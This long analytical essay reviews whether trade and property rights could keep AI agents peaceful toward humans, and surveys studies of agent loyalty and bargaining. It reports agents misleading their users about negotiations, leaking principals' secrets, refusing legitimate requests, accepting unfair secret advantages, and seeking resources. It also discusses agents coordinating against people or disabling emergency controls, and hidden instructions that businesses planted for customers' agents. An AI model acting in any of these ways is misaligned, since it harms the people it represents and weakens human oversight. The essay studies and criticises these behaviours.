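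Another simplification makes peace more likely in the model. An attacker ends up with 5,000 points, even if it has already earned thousands from trade. A real attacker could keep its earlier profits, so it would compare the gain from attacking with what it still expects to earn from trade. If only another 1,000 deals were worth making, future trade would bring in 3,000 points and an attack 5,000. Peace therefore requires people to keep having something valuable to offer. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, the agreement could unravel from that deal backwards, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round.

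Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could copy itself or expect to become a hundred times more capable within a few years. This research is therefore weak evidence about agents whose power is growing quickly.

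### Rights that could make agents stronger

An agent that can own property can use it to become more powerful. It might trade peacefully until it has bought enough computing power to win a war with almost no losses, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously but argue that conflict is practically certain without rights, so where granting rights changes the outcome, it should usually reduce the risk.

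Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. Agents could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. A violation might do no immediate harm, so the fine would depend on how much it helped the agent become ungovernable. Salib and Goldstein think that rights make punishment possible, because agents with property would have something to lose.

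The duties need enforcement for as long as agents might want to break them, so the proposal works best if humans can still detect and punish violations by agents almost strong enough to defeat humans.

### Almost any goal benefits from resources

The opposing case begins with agents' need for resources. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI agents with almost any goal would develop the same "basic drives", including a drive to acquire resources. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that acquiring resources tends to increase an agent's influence and freedom of action. An agent built to make paperclips will resist destruction if it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. For the same reason, it will try to keep its present goal and to obtain more metal and energy.

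The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps it achieve another goal, and such goals converge if agents with very different final goals share them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of *n* regions, and an agent uses resources to act in each of them. The agent chooses the plan that gives the highest total utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the final state *s* of each region:

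*U*(*s*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes this total. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may need resources to get started but eventually replaces them and produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to build them.

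Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and has a plan that takes nothing from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the region offers a "cheap lunch" (a way to gain resources) that requires only resources the plan leaves unused, the agent can add it to the plan without reducing its total utility. If the extra resources make a better result possible elsewhere, the agent has a reason to take them.

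For example, suppose an agent that values only paperclips has four spare units of energy. It could use them to cover a valley with solar panels and get back 20 units. People farm the valley, and the agent's best plan is to cover their fields, even though it has nothing against them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent will not leave people alone unless it places some value on the state of the region where they live, though even that may not protect them.

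### When an agent would trade and when it would take

Others had suggested that cooperation and trade are convergent goals too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree only for cases where the agent gains more from them than from taking the resources by force or other means. Suppose a valley is worth 100 to an agent, the farmers who own it would sell it for 30, and the agent would lose 20 through damage and retaliation if it seized the valley. Buying leaves the agent with 70 and seizing leaves it with 80, so it seizes the valley. If the farmers, the courts or other agents could raise the expected loss from seizure to 40, the agent would buy.

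Salib and Goldstein's game follows the same rule, so the two positions are more alike than they first appear. The theorem covers resources that an agent can obtain without lasting loss. If people can fight back, an agent that takes their land suffers a lasting loss, so the theorem no longer covers that land.

The model also has only one agent. Other people can matter only through how a region responds to the agent's actions, so the model contains no rivals, alliances or courts unless someone builds them into those responses. It assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan, cares only about the final state of the universe, and can act in each region independently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions do not have such clean boundaries.

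The conclusion is strongest for open-ended goals, where more resources always allow a better result. An agent whose only task is to translate a letter gains nothing from the valley once it has the computing power it needs. The theorem implies that taking the valley would not make its result worse, but this gives the agent no reason to take it. For the same reason, Drexler's bounded services would be less of a concern.

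Philosophers also disagree about how much the general argument predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for many goals has some truth but may not help much in predicting behaviour. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is sceptical about this theorem and others like it. Whether agents trained on human text have goals of the required kind has to be tested by experiment, because mathematics cannot settle it.

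### A wage that is too low to live on

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. If they sold their land and other resources outright, they would have only their work left to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that agents might keep buying human work even after the agents became better than people at every task. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which is also why the generalist agent in an earlier example left checking company filings to a less capable agent.

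In one hypothetical example, an agent's only aim is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than people could, but that would take computing power it would rather use to find primes. It therefore hires people to look after the servers in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

The logic is correct, but it does not show that the pay will be enough to live on. Suppose that in an hour an agent can make 100 units of food or 100 machine parts, while a person can make 1 unit of food or 2 parts. The agent gives up one unit of food for each part it makes, and the person gives up only half a unit. Both can gain if the person makes parts and sells them to the agent.

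The agent will give at most one unit of food for a part, because it could make the part itself by giving up one unit of food. The person can therefore earn up to 2 units of food an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day, compared with 8 from growing food. If the person needs 20 units a day, they will still not have enough food, even if trade doubles their income.

Suppose that before the agents arrived, this person rented good land where they could grow 3 units of food an hour, or 24 a day. Agents can do more with the land and offer a higher rent, so the person has to move to poor land where they can grow only 1 unit an hour. The move reduces their income from 24 units a day to 8, and trade with the agents then raises it to 16.

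Progress in AI could raise or lower the wage. A person making parts can earn at most 2 × *F*/*P* units of food an hour, where an agent can make either *F* units of food or *P* parts in an hour.

| Agent's hourly output | Most food it would pay for a part | Person's highest daily income in food |
|---|---|---|
| 100 food or 100 parts | 1 | 16, from making parts |
| 1,000 food or 100 parts | 10 | 160, from making parts |
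| 100 food or 1,000 parts | 0.1 | 8, from growing food |

Human workers can become rich if agents get better at producing what people need. But if agents get better at the work that people sell, the wage for that work falls until it is no longer worth selling. Salib and Goldstein argue that more capable agents generally have more to gain from hiring people, because the agents' own time or computing power becomes more valuable. Their argument describes the second row, but greater capability could also lead to the third.

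Salib and Goldstein recognise that people and agents may compete for what people need to live. People do not need specialised computer chips, so an agent that is short of chips can hire people without giving up any chips. But if the agent is short of energy, every person it keeps alive uses some of the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that the agent then has a strong incentive to seize the energy supply and let people starve. Land creates the same problem in the food example.

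They suggest that a powerful agent might solve an energy shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors. This might help for a time, but agents with open-ended goals would probably expand until another resource ran short. People would be safe only if they did not need that resource.

### Income from land and taxes

Hanson's retirees do not need wages, because they own things. This answers the food example well if people own the land. An owner who could grow 24 units of food a day could instead rent out the land and earn 16 units by making parts. They would refuse a rent below 8 units, since it would leave them worse off, so their income would be at least 24 units and they would have enough to eat. The arrival of agents harms the tenant but cannot harm an owner who can refuse a bad offer and whose other opportunities stay the same.

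The answer therefore depends on who owns land and capital when agents arrive, and many people own neither. An owner might also sell the land, spend the money and end up in the tenant's position.

Taxes could help people who own nothing. An agent that grows food for eight hours produces 800 units, so feeding people takes only a tiny share of its output. A 0.5% tax would bring in 4 units, enough to raise one worker's income from 16 to 20.

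The payments would be hard to sustain. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would honour protections that benefit agents at people's expense, and there is the same reason to doubt that agents would keep paying taxes for people's benefit. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though these companies cannot vote, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. If agents held most of the power, people would depend on similar restraint from them but might not have similar benefits to offer in return. Even obedient agents might gradually erode people's influence over such decisions.

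### Would agents protect human property for their own sake?

Hanson's condition suggests another reply. Agents that trade with one another need secure property and enforceable contracts. If they confiscated human savings, any agent might fear that it would be next. Even agents with no use for people might therefore let them keep their property, because the precedent would put the agents' own property at too much risk.

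Whether this works depends on how easily agents could make an exception for people, and history gives reasons for doubt. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to these merchants could not recover their money and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The persecution damaged trade well beyond its victims, as the optimists' argument predicts. But this damage did not stop the confiscation, and the Inquisition profited from the assets it seized.

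Agents might also be able to specify more clearly than the Inquisition did whose property could be taken. If every agent knew that only human property was at risk, taking it would do less damage to trust among agents. Optimists would need to show that humans and agents rely so heavily on the same courts, records and promises that agents could not remove the protection for humans without endangering their own.

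### Cheap coordination among agents

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term risks of AI, argues that AIs may be able to coordinate with one another far more easily than people can. He attributes much of people's difficulty in cooperating to agreements they cannot enforce. Employees avoid work, managers spend money watching them, and departments fight for budgets, although everyone might be better off if they all stopped. Copies of one agent with the same goal would have little reason to behave like this. Agents with different goals might inspect each other's code, or merge into a single agent that pursues a combination of their aims.

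Enforcement matters because a side that loses under an agreement may break it. Suppose two countries, A and B, both know that A would win a war between them with a probability of 90%, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and give A control on nine of the ten numbers. Each would have the same chance of winning and save $1 trillion. But if A would invade anyway after losing the roll, B's overall chance of defeat would rise from 90% to 99%. B has no reason to accept unless something binds A to the result.

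Two agents that could verify each other's commitments might make such a deal. People can't let others inspect their minds, and one government cannot fully bind the next. Agents could then settle their conflicts with each other peacefully while their conflicts with people remained unresolved. They could also form an alliance against people more easily than people could form one against them.

Close coordination among agents is a serious problem for the case for trade, which works better if agents are rivals. Rival agents may need neutral courts, and an agent threatened by the others might side with people. Agents that coordinate perfectly would need neither courts nor human allies. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contract and property rights might stop protecting people if agents could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, which is one reason they would deny agents a right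 to reproduce.

Easy coordination between agents is possible but not established. An agent may be unable to predict another's behavior from its code, and an agent might show one program while running another. People could also benefit from the same coordination tools if they had loyal agents to negotiate for them and check the other side's promises, but this version of the optimistic case was supposed to work without loyal agents.

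### Power, the cost of conflict and the need for people

Both sides of the debate accept that an agent will trade when it gains more from trading than from taking what others have. The two sides differ mainly over how strong agents will become, how much they would lose in a conflict, and how long they will need institutions that include people.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the first two points with a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from war, so any peaceful division that gives both more than 40% is better for both than fighting. If agents instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, agents could expect about 94% from war and people about 5%. A peaceful division would still be possible, but people could get at most about 6%.

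Even this share might be enough for Hanson's comfortable retirement, because 5% of an economy a hundred times larger would be five times the size of today's entire economy. Keeping the share would be harder. If agents continued to grow stronger, they could demand a new division whenever their chances improved, and nothing would hold them to the earlier agreement, just as nothing holds country A to the result of the die.

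People could try to ensure that agents continue to have much to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable off switch would help, and so would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing these chips would hurt agents much more than people, who could still do most ordinary computing on other hardware. But agents would also have a reason to disable such a system before doing anything else, and an accident could do great damage.

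At present, agents need institutions that include people, because people own the computers and staff the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, while people still have more power than agents and giving up some control is a convincing sign of good faith. They add that acting too early carries little risk, since people would probably unite to withdraw the rights if agents did something frightening. This reassurance weakens their main argument, because agents have little reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw. If people could not withdraw the rights, granting them by mistake would be dangerous.

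## Do agents pursue what the people they represent want?

Of the versions of the optimistic case, only trade under law can work without loyal agents. In the others, people benefit only if their agents represent them well, and an agent can fail in three ways. It may misunderstand what its principal wants, for example by booking a hotel on the beach for someone who wanted to be near a station. It may be a weaker negotiator than the other side's agent, and pay €75 for a room that a better one would have got for €50. Or it may pursue a goal other than its principal's, such as earning a commission for its provider.

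Cooperative AI researchers largely leave it to alignment researchers to deal with agents that misunderstand what people want or have aims that conflict with theirs. They concentrate on bargaining skill, and their optimism depends on that skill being widely shared. The Google DeepMind proposal depends on bids reflecting what users want, and equal budgets only partly make up for having a weak agent. Krier's proposal is the most demanding, because his agents would put a price on matters as serious as a child's exposure to diesel fumes without asking each time. Even under a common body of law, people would have to bargain competently with agents far more capable than themselves.

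### A market in which Claude did the haggling

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings for them in December 2025. The agents ran on the company's Claude models, and each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed every participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

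Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and did not know this. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

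The agents sometimes misread people. One bought the man it represented the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another invented details about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Even so, most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The weaker model put people at a measurable disadvantage.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
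|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

Each price difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one extreme case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

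Telling an agent to negotiate hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's characteristics and instructions do affect how their agents perform. So it is unclear whether users can make up for a weak agent by instructing it well.

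Opening offers may explain part of the gap. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents accurately worked out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better terms. Their final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. The sales of a ruby in Project Deal fit this pattern. Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked for $40 and got $35.

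### Did the losing side notice?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight participants also compared their results from two mixed markets, one where Opus represented them and one where Haiku did. Seventeen preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

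Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since a 17 to 11 split among 28 people is compatible with a true preference for Opus of anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Some participants may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. But they saw the results of all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers never do, so a bad price would probably be harder to notice outside the experiment.

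Models were assigned at random, so the price comparison is credible for this group. It is less informative about other markets because the participants were Anthropic staff who volunteered to trade with colleagues, the company tested only its own models, and no business was trying to exploit anyone's agent. Where goods are scarcer, the disadvantage could go beyond price. Lee and colleagues warn that well-resourced users' agents might repeatedly take all the appointment slots, and suggest that platforms could use caps or priority queues.

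### What agents tell their users

An obvious remedy is for the agent to consult its user during a negotiation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In one condition, the agent received a written description of what its user wanted. In the other, it had to ask a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

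Consulting the user raised the user's payout by 13.7% on average, even though the agent started with less information. The gain disappeared when the user gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

However, agents misled their own users at least once in 14.3% of these negotiations, mostly by misreporting what had happened. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Terra also simulated the users, and another OpenAI model judged the transcripts, so the ranking of models needs independent confirmation.

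Misleading the user had almost no correlation with the payout, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a malfunction rather than a bargaining tactic. It still matters for loyalty, because a user who wasn't at the negotiation has to rely mostly on the agent's account of it.

Users can also reduce the benefit of an AI's proposals by overriding them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. The AI's proposals created more total gain for the group than the players' own, but players who could edit or ignore the proposals often did so and lost much of the benefit. Some may have had good reason, since a proposal that is best for the group may not be best for the player who makes it.

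### Helping the wrong person

Developers usually train an assistant to help whoever is talking to it, and in a negotiation that is often the other party. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a woman asking $15,000 for her car. She tells her agent in confidence that she would accept $12,000. The buyer asks the agent for the lowest price she would take, and the agent reveals it.

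Li and Shi built a test of 75 such situations and ran 13 models on its core items. Nine failed less than 20% of the time. Three failed more than half the time, mainly because they refused their own principal's legitimate requests, such as summarising her notes. Instructions and extra training could make an agent more discreet, but not without also making it refuse more often. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle telephone disputes, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

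*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty do not specify how an agent should protect the bargaining position of the person it represents. The researchers trained a small model to withhold exploitable information and resist manipulation. This did not worsen its results on separate tests of mathematics and narrative reasoning. This kind of loyalty may therefore be something developers have neglected and could add.

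An agent can also complete a task without serving its user's interests. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, four models scheduled meetings and bought products for a user. They completed nearly every task, but often got the user a much worse result than was available.

It may also be unclear who the principal is. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested agents that reported to company executives. In one trial, the company's projected income was $30,000 short of the target that would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus, and cancelling a research programme would save $75,000. The models tested could openly cite such a bonus as a business reason without treating it as a conflict of interest. An agent that does this puts the executive's interests ahead of those of the company they are both supposed to serve.

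### Markets where sellers know more than buyers

Car owners often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed the repair they paid for. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for them with four seller agents and four buyer agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Each buyer had either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. A small treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems. A big treatment cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Sellers could undertreat, by giving the small treatment for a big problem, or overcharge, by billing a small treatment as a big one.

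Erlei and Meub varied the rules for sellers, who were free to do as they liked, had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, or had to solve the buyer's problem. They also varied one sentence in the sellers' instructions, which set the seller's objective: to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximise their combined payoff. Some sellers received no objective.

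In one-off markets without restrictions, sellers with no objective and sellers maximising their own payoff always intended to cheat, and buyers stayed away. When sellers had to solve the problem, every buyer took part. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part even without this requirement. The table compares these longer markets, with unrestricted sellers whom buyers could not recognise from one round to the next, with a 2011 laboratory experiment on people.

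| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 13% | 2.36 |
| AI, no objective | Nearly 100% | 62% | 47% | 2.04 |
| AI, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 50% | 1.31 |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 4% | 89% | −0.01 |
| AI, combined payoff | 6% | 7% | 87% | −0.82 |

One sentence in the sellers' instructions was enough to turn near-universal undertreatment into near-universal honesty. But the honest agents charged so little that they earned nothing or lost money, so a business would have little reason to choose those instructions. The sellers who cheated to maximise their own payoff were doing what a ruthless owner would want, while the buyers were poorly represented.

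The buyers' agents considered prices but not sellers' incentives. If a seller charges 5 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, and the buyer can check which one was given, the seller makes a profit of 3 on the small treatment and 1 on the big one. A careful buyer would therefore expect undertreatment, but GPT-5.1 did not reason this way. Letting buyers check the treatment raised the share of gains achieved from 13% to 34% among people, but lowered it from 47% to 9% when the AI sellers had no objective.

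The study covers one model, which the researchers told to stay in character and find a strategy for a game. The comparison with human sellers is not exact, because they could earn 1.6 by not trading, while AI sellers who did not trade earned nothing.

### Accepting an advantage that harms others

An agent may need to refuse some ways of pursuing its principal's interests. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models an advantage in competitive games and told them that it was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging the unfairness. The other two always refused, but they accepted between about half and all of the offers when neutral wording replaced the warning.

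Most models also kept accepting when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points. One of the two models that refused also refused fair tools that were open to everyone, so its refusals may have reflected general wariness more than concern for the other players.

The agents were playing for themselves, and one game was about bluffing, so an agent might have treated an unfair advantage as part of the fun. The results are therefore better evidence of restraint than of loyalty. But a real agent that took such an offer without asking could expose its principal to a lawsuit. It might also secretly coordinate with other agents to keep prices high. Krier's rule that an agent must put the law ahead of its user's instructions will not prevent this if the agent recognises wrongdoing only when someone labels it.

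### Agents that need resources to keep running

An agent might also develop aims that the people it represents never gave it. Theorists expect agents with a wide range of goals to seek resources. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether agents that depend on resources start to trade and bargain without anyone assigning them an economic role.

The experiment used 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent began with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day and a little more each time it used its model, and it dropped out when it had none left. Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity problems, but there were only three problems a day for six agents. They could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. In some worlds, the winner of the election decided who got the work.

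In a trial world with no paid work, the agents talked and voted but never transferred energy. In the twelve main worlds, they made 86 transfers, including loans and gifts that kept other agents running. Some candidates promised work in return for votes. One agent won an election after such a promise, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

Nobody told the agents to lend or to trade votes, which supports Zhang and Shang's interpretation. Removing an instruction to survive also made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. However, the transfers totaled only 135 units, about 4% of all the energy the agents started with or earned, and two of the twelve worlds had no transfers.

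The setup also supplied much of what the agents appeared to invent. It included a currency, scarce jobs, elections and a way to make payments, and the models had learned from human writing, which describes many loans and broken campaign promises. When Zhang and Shang removed the consequences of running out of energy, transfers almost disappeared, but the agents still competed for work they no longer needed. Dependence on resources may therefore explain the transfers better than it explains the politics. The claim that trade requires paid work is based on only one world without paid work.

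None of these agents represented anyone, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would neglect its user to secure its own resources. To test this, researchers would have to give agents a user to serve and a budget they could divert.

### Can competition weed out disloyal agents?

Krier admits that checking whether an agent is aligned with its user is the hardest part of his proposal. He still expects users to abandon disloyal agents, because nobody wants an agent that games its instructions, many companies can adapt and sell models, and users are less locked in to agents than to social networks.

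This is convincing for failures that users can see, such as a second snowboard, but less so for a bad price. Suppose that prices for similar goods have a standard deviation of about $10, and that one agent's deals are $2.50 worse on average than another's. A user would need about 250 deals with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Anthropic could detect a similar difference in a week because it sold the same items in parallel markets, which no household can do.

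Some failures are even harder to spot. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that users often can't see an agent's most important decisions, including which options it leaves out. Small biases towards the platform can add up over a long task even if every step seems helpful. And if agents misreport negotiations to their users, as some did in Pan and colleagues' experiment, users will judge the agents on false information.

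Delegating the judgement to another agent may not help. In Erlei and Meub's longer markets, some buyers could recognise sellers who had cheated them. When sellers were maximising their own payoff, these buyers kept buying and earned a total of 55, although they would have earned 102 by staying out. This kind of reputation did help buyers using the same model when sellers had no objective, raising their total from 103 to 184.

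Competition could still work if someone else did the measuring. A company that buys thousands of parts could compare agents on its own purchases, and a consumer organisation could publish results for everyone else. Users can also protect themselves from some biases once they know about them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a request of roughly twenty words stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, though this defence did not cover harmful products.

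Even well-informed users might not choose the most loyal agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, so many may accept slightly worse deals from an agent that is pleasant and convenient. Users are entitled to make that choice if they know how much worse the deals are. Krier's argument therefore needs independent tests of agents as well as easy switching. Researchers currently have better evidence that agents differ than that customers act on the differences.

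### What evidence would settle the question

Satisfaction surveys are a poor measure of an agent's loyalty if users do not notice bad deals. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) therefore calls for objective measures of whether an agent has done its duty, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' bargaining with the best strategy that game theory predicts. The comparison can show whether an agent gained value for the person it represents, gave it away or destroyed it through delay. But in both approaches, the researchers already know what that person wants.

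To test for misreading, researchers could let real users study the options at length and compare their choices with those of their agents. To measure weakness, they could repeat Project Deal with strangers, real businesses and models from several developers, and have an outside group assign the agents. To detect conflicting aims, they could secretly change the commission that an agent's provider earns, keep the user's instructions the same, and see whether the agent's recommendations change.

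Testing Krier's claim about competition would require a longer trial in which people can switch agents every month. Half would see independent scores of how well each agent had served its users, and half would have only their own experience. If disloyal agents lost customers equally fast in both groups, it would show that people can detect disloyalty on their own. If those agents lost customers only in the group with scores, it would mean that competition depends on someone having the access and money to produce the scores.

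## Does trade between agents produce the promised gains?

Even perfectly loyal agents would benefit people only if they found and completed worthwhile trades. In Project Deal, Claude agents struck 186 deals, but this number doesn't show how many good deals they missed or whether each item went to the person who valued it most. Researchers can measure both in laboratory markets because they decide what an item is worth to every buyer and what it costs every seller.

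### How researchers score a market

The surplus from a trade is what the good is worth to the buyer minus what it costs the seller. A market's allocative efficiency is the total surplus from all its trades divided by the highest total possible.

Suppose three buyers value a good at €10, €8 and €6, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of €3, €5 and €7. The surplus is largest when the buyers at €10 and €8 buy from the sellers at €3 and €5. Those goods are worth €18 to the buyers and cost €8 to supply, so the surplus is €10. The remaining buyer and seller should not trade, because they would lose €1 between them. If the buyers at €10 and €6 instead trade with the sellers at €5 and €3, the surplus is €5 plus €3, or 80% of the maximum. The number of trades is still right, but the surplus is €2 lower because a buyer who values the good at €6 has taken the place of one who values it at €8.

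Prices only divide the surplus, so a market can score 100% even if the sellers keep all of it. Some experiments also measure consumer welfare, the buyers' share of the surplus.

### A classic auction with AI traders

In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith published experiments with the double auction, the type of market most stock exchanges use. Buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when someone accepts the best offer from the other side. Each of Smith's traders knew only their own value or cost, but prices still moved towards the competitive equilibrium, where buyers want as many units as sellers will supply and the total gains from trade are as large as possible.

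Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. The equilibrium price was $2.00, and the maximum surplus was $7.50 a round. Each round had 300 turns, which went to agents chosen at random. The table shows averages over ten runs. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, in per cent.

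| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| People (Smith) | – | – | 11.8% | 3.5% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the equilibrium, and even its prices remained about three times as spread out as people's. Struski and colleagues conclude that AI agents converge more slowly than people, or not at all, and allocate goods less efficiently. They give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, so the direct comparison covers only prices and the number of trades. People completed between five and seven trades a round, while GPT-5.4 agents averaged between two and four.

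The GPT-5.4 agents missed trades because they held out for the last cent. Agents usually improved on the best offer by $0.01, so if the best bid is $1 and the lowest asking price is $3, closing the gap takes about 200 turns, and the round may end before many pairs have traded. Gemini agents typically accepted an offer once the gap had narrowed to about 50 cents. More turns might have helped GPT-5.4, but a market also loses more gains when it takes longer to reach the right price.

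A lack of intelligence probably doesn't explain this. Miller and Drexler knew in 1988 that software traders with simple rules could do about as well as people in such markets, and in this experiment the smallest model did best. But the experiment included only three models and wasn't designed to compare model sizes.

### Finding the right seller among many

Buyers in a double auction don't have to search for a seller or check what they are getting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, studies these tasks in a simulated market. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music. It could search, ask businesses questions, receive proposals and pay.

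Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare by adding up customers' gains and losses. They valued an order at twice the average price of the requested items if it met every requirement and at nothing if it did not. For example, if the items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal was worth $40, and a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. A customer who paid $18 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating lost $18.

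The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models. With perfect search, the system gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, and the agent only had to find out the details and choose. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum possible consumer welfare. With ordinary search, agents wrote their own queries and received pages of ten results based on menu items. Welfare was lower, but the commercial models still did better than a customer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking anything else. Agents that talk to each other can therefore provide some of the benefit that optimists expect.

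Giving agents more options left consumers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, consumer welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Extra options would never hurt a perfect agent, because it could ignore any it didn't need. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its users were no better off.

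The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold. Accepting the first good offer can be sensible if a delay would hurt the customer and the offers are similar. But if most customers' agents do this, a restaurant may gain more from responding faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. The habit may also explain why more choice led to worse results, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable proposal first.

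Some businesses cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews or hiding instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted these tricks, but GPT-4o and two of the small models were vulnerable to them, and often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used hidden instructions.

### Can agents do without money?

If agents can hold any number of conversations at almost no cost, they might be able to barter. On Imas's blog, Imas and Krishnan describe testing this with agents that each started with one good and wanted another.

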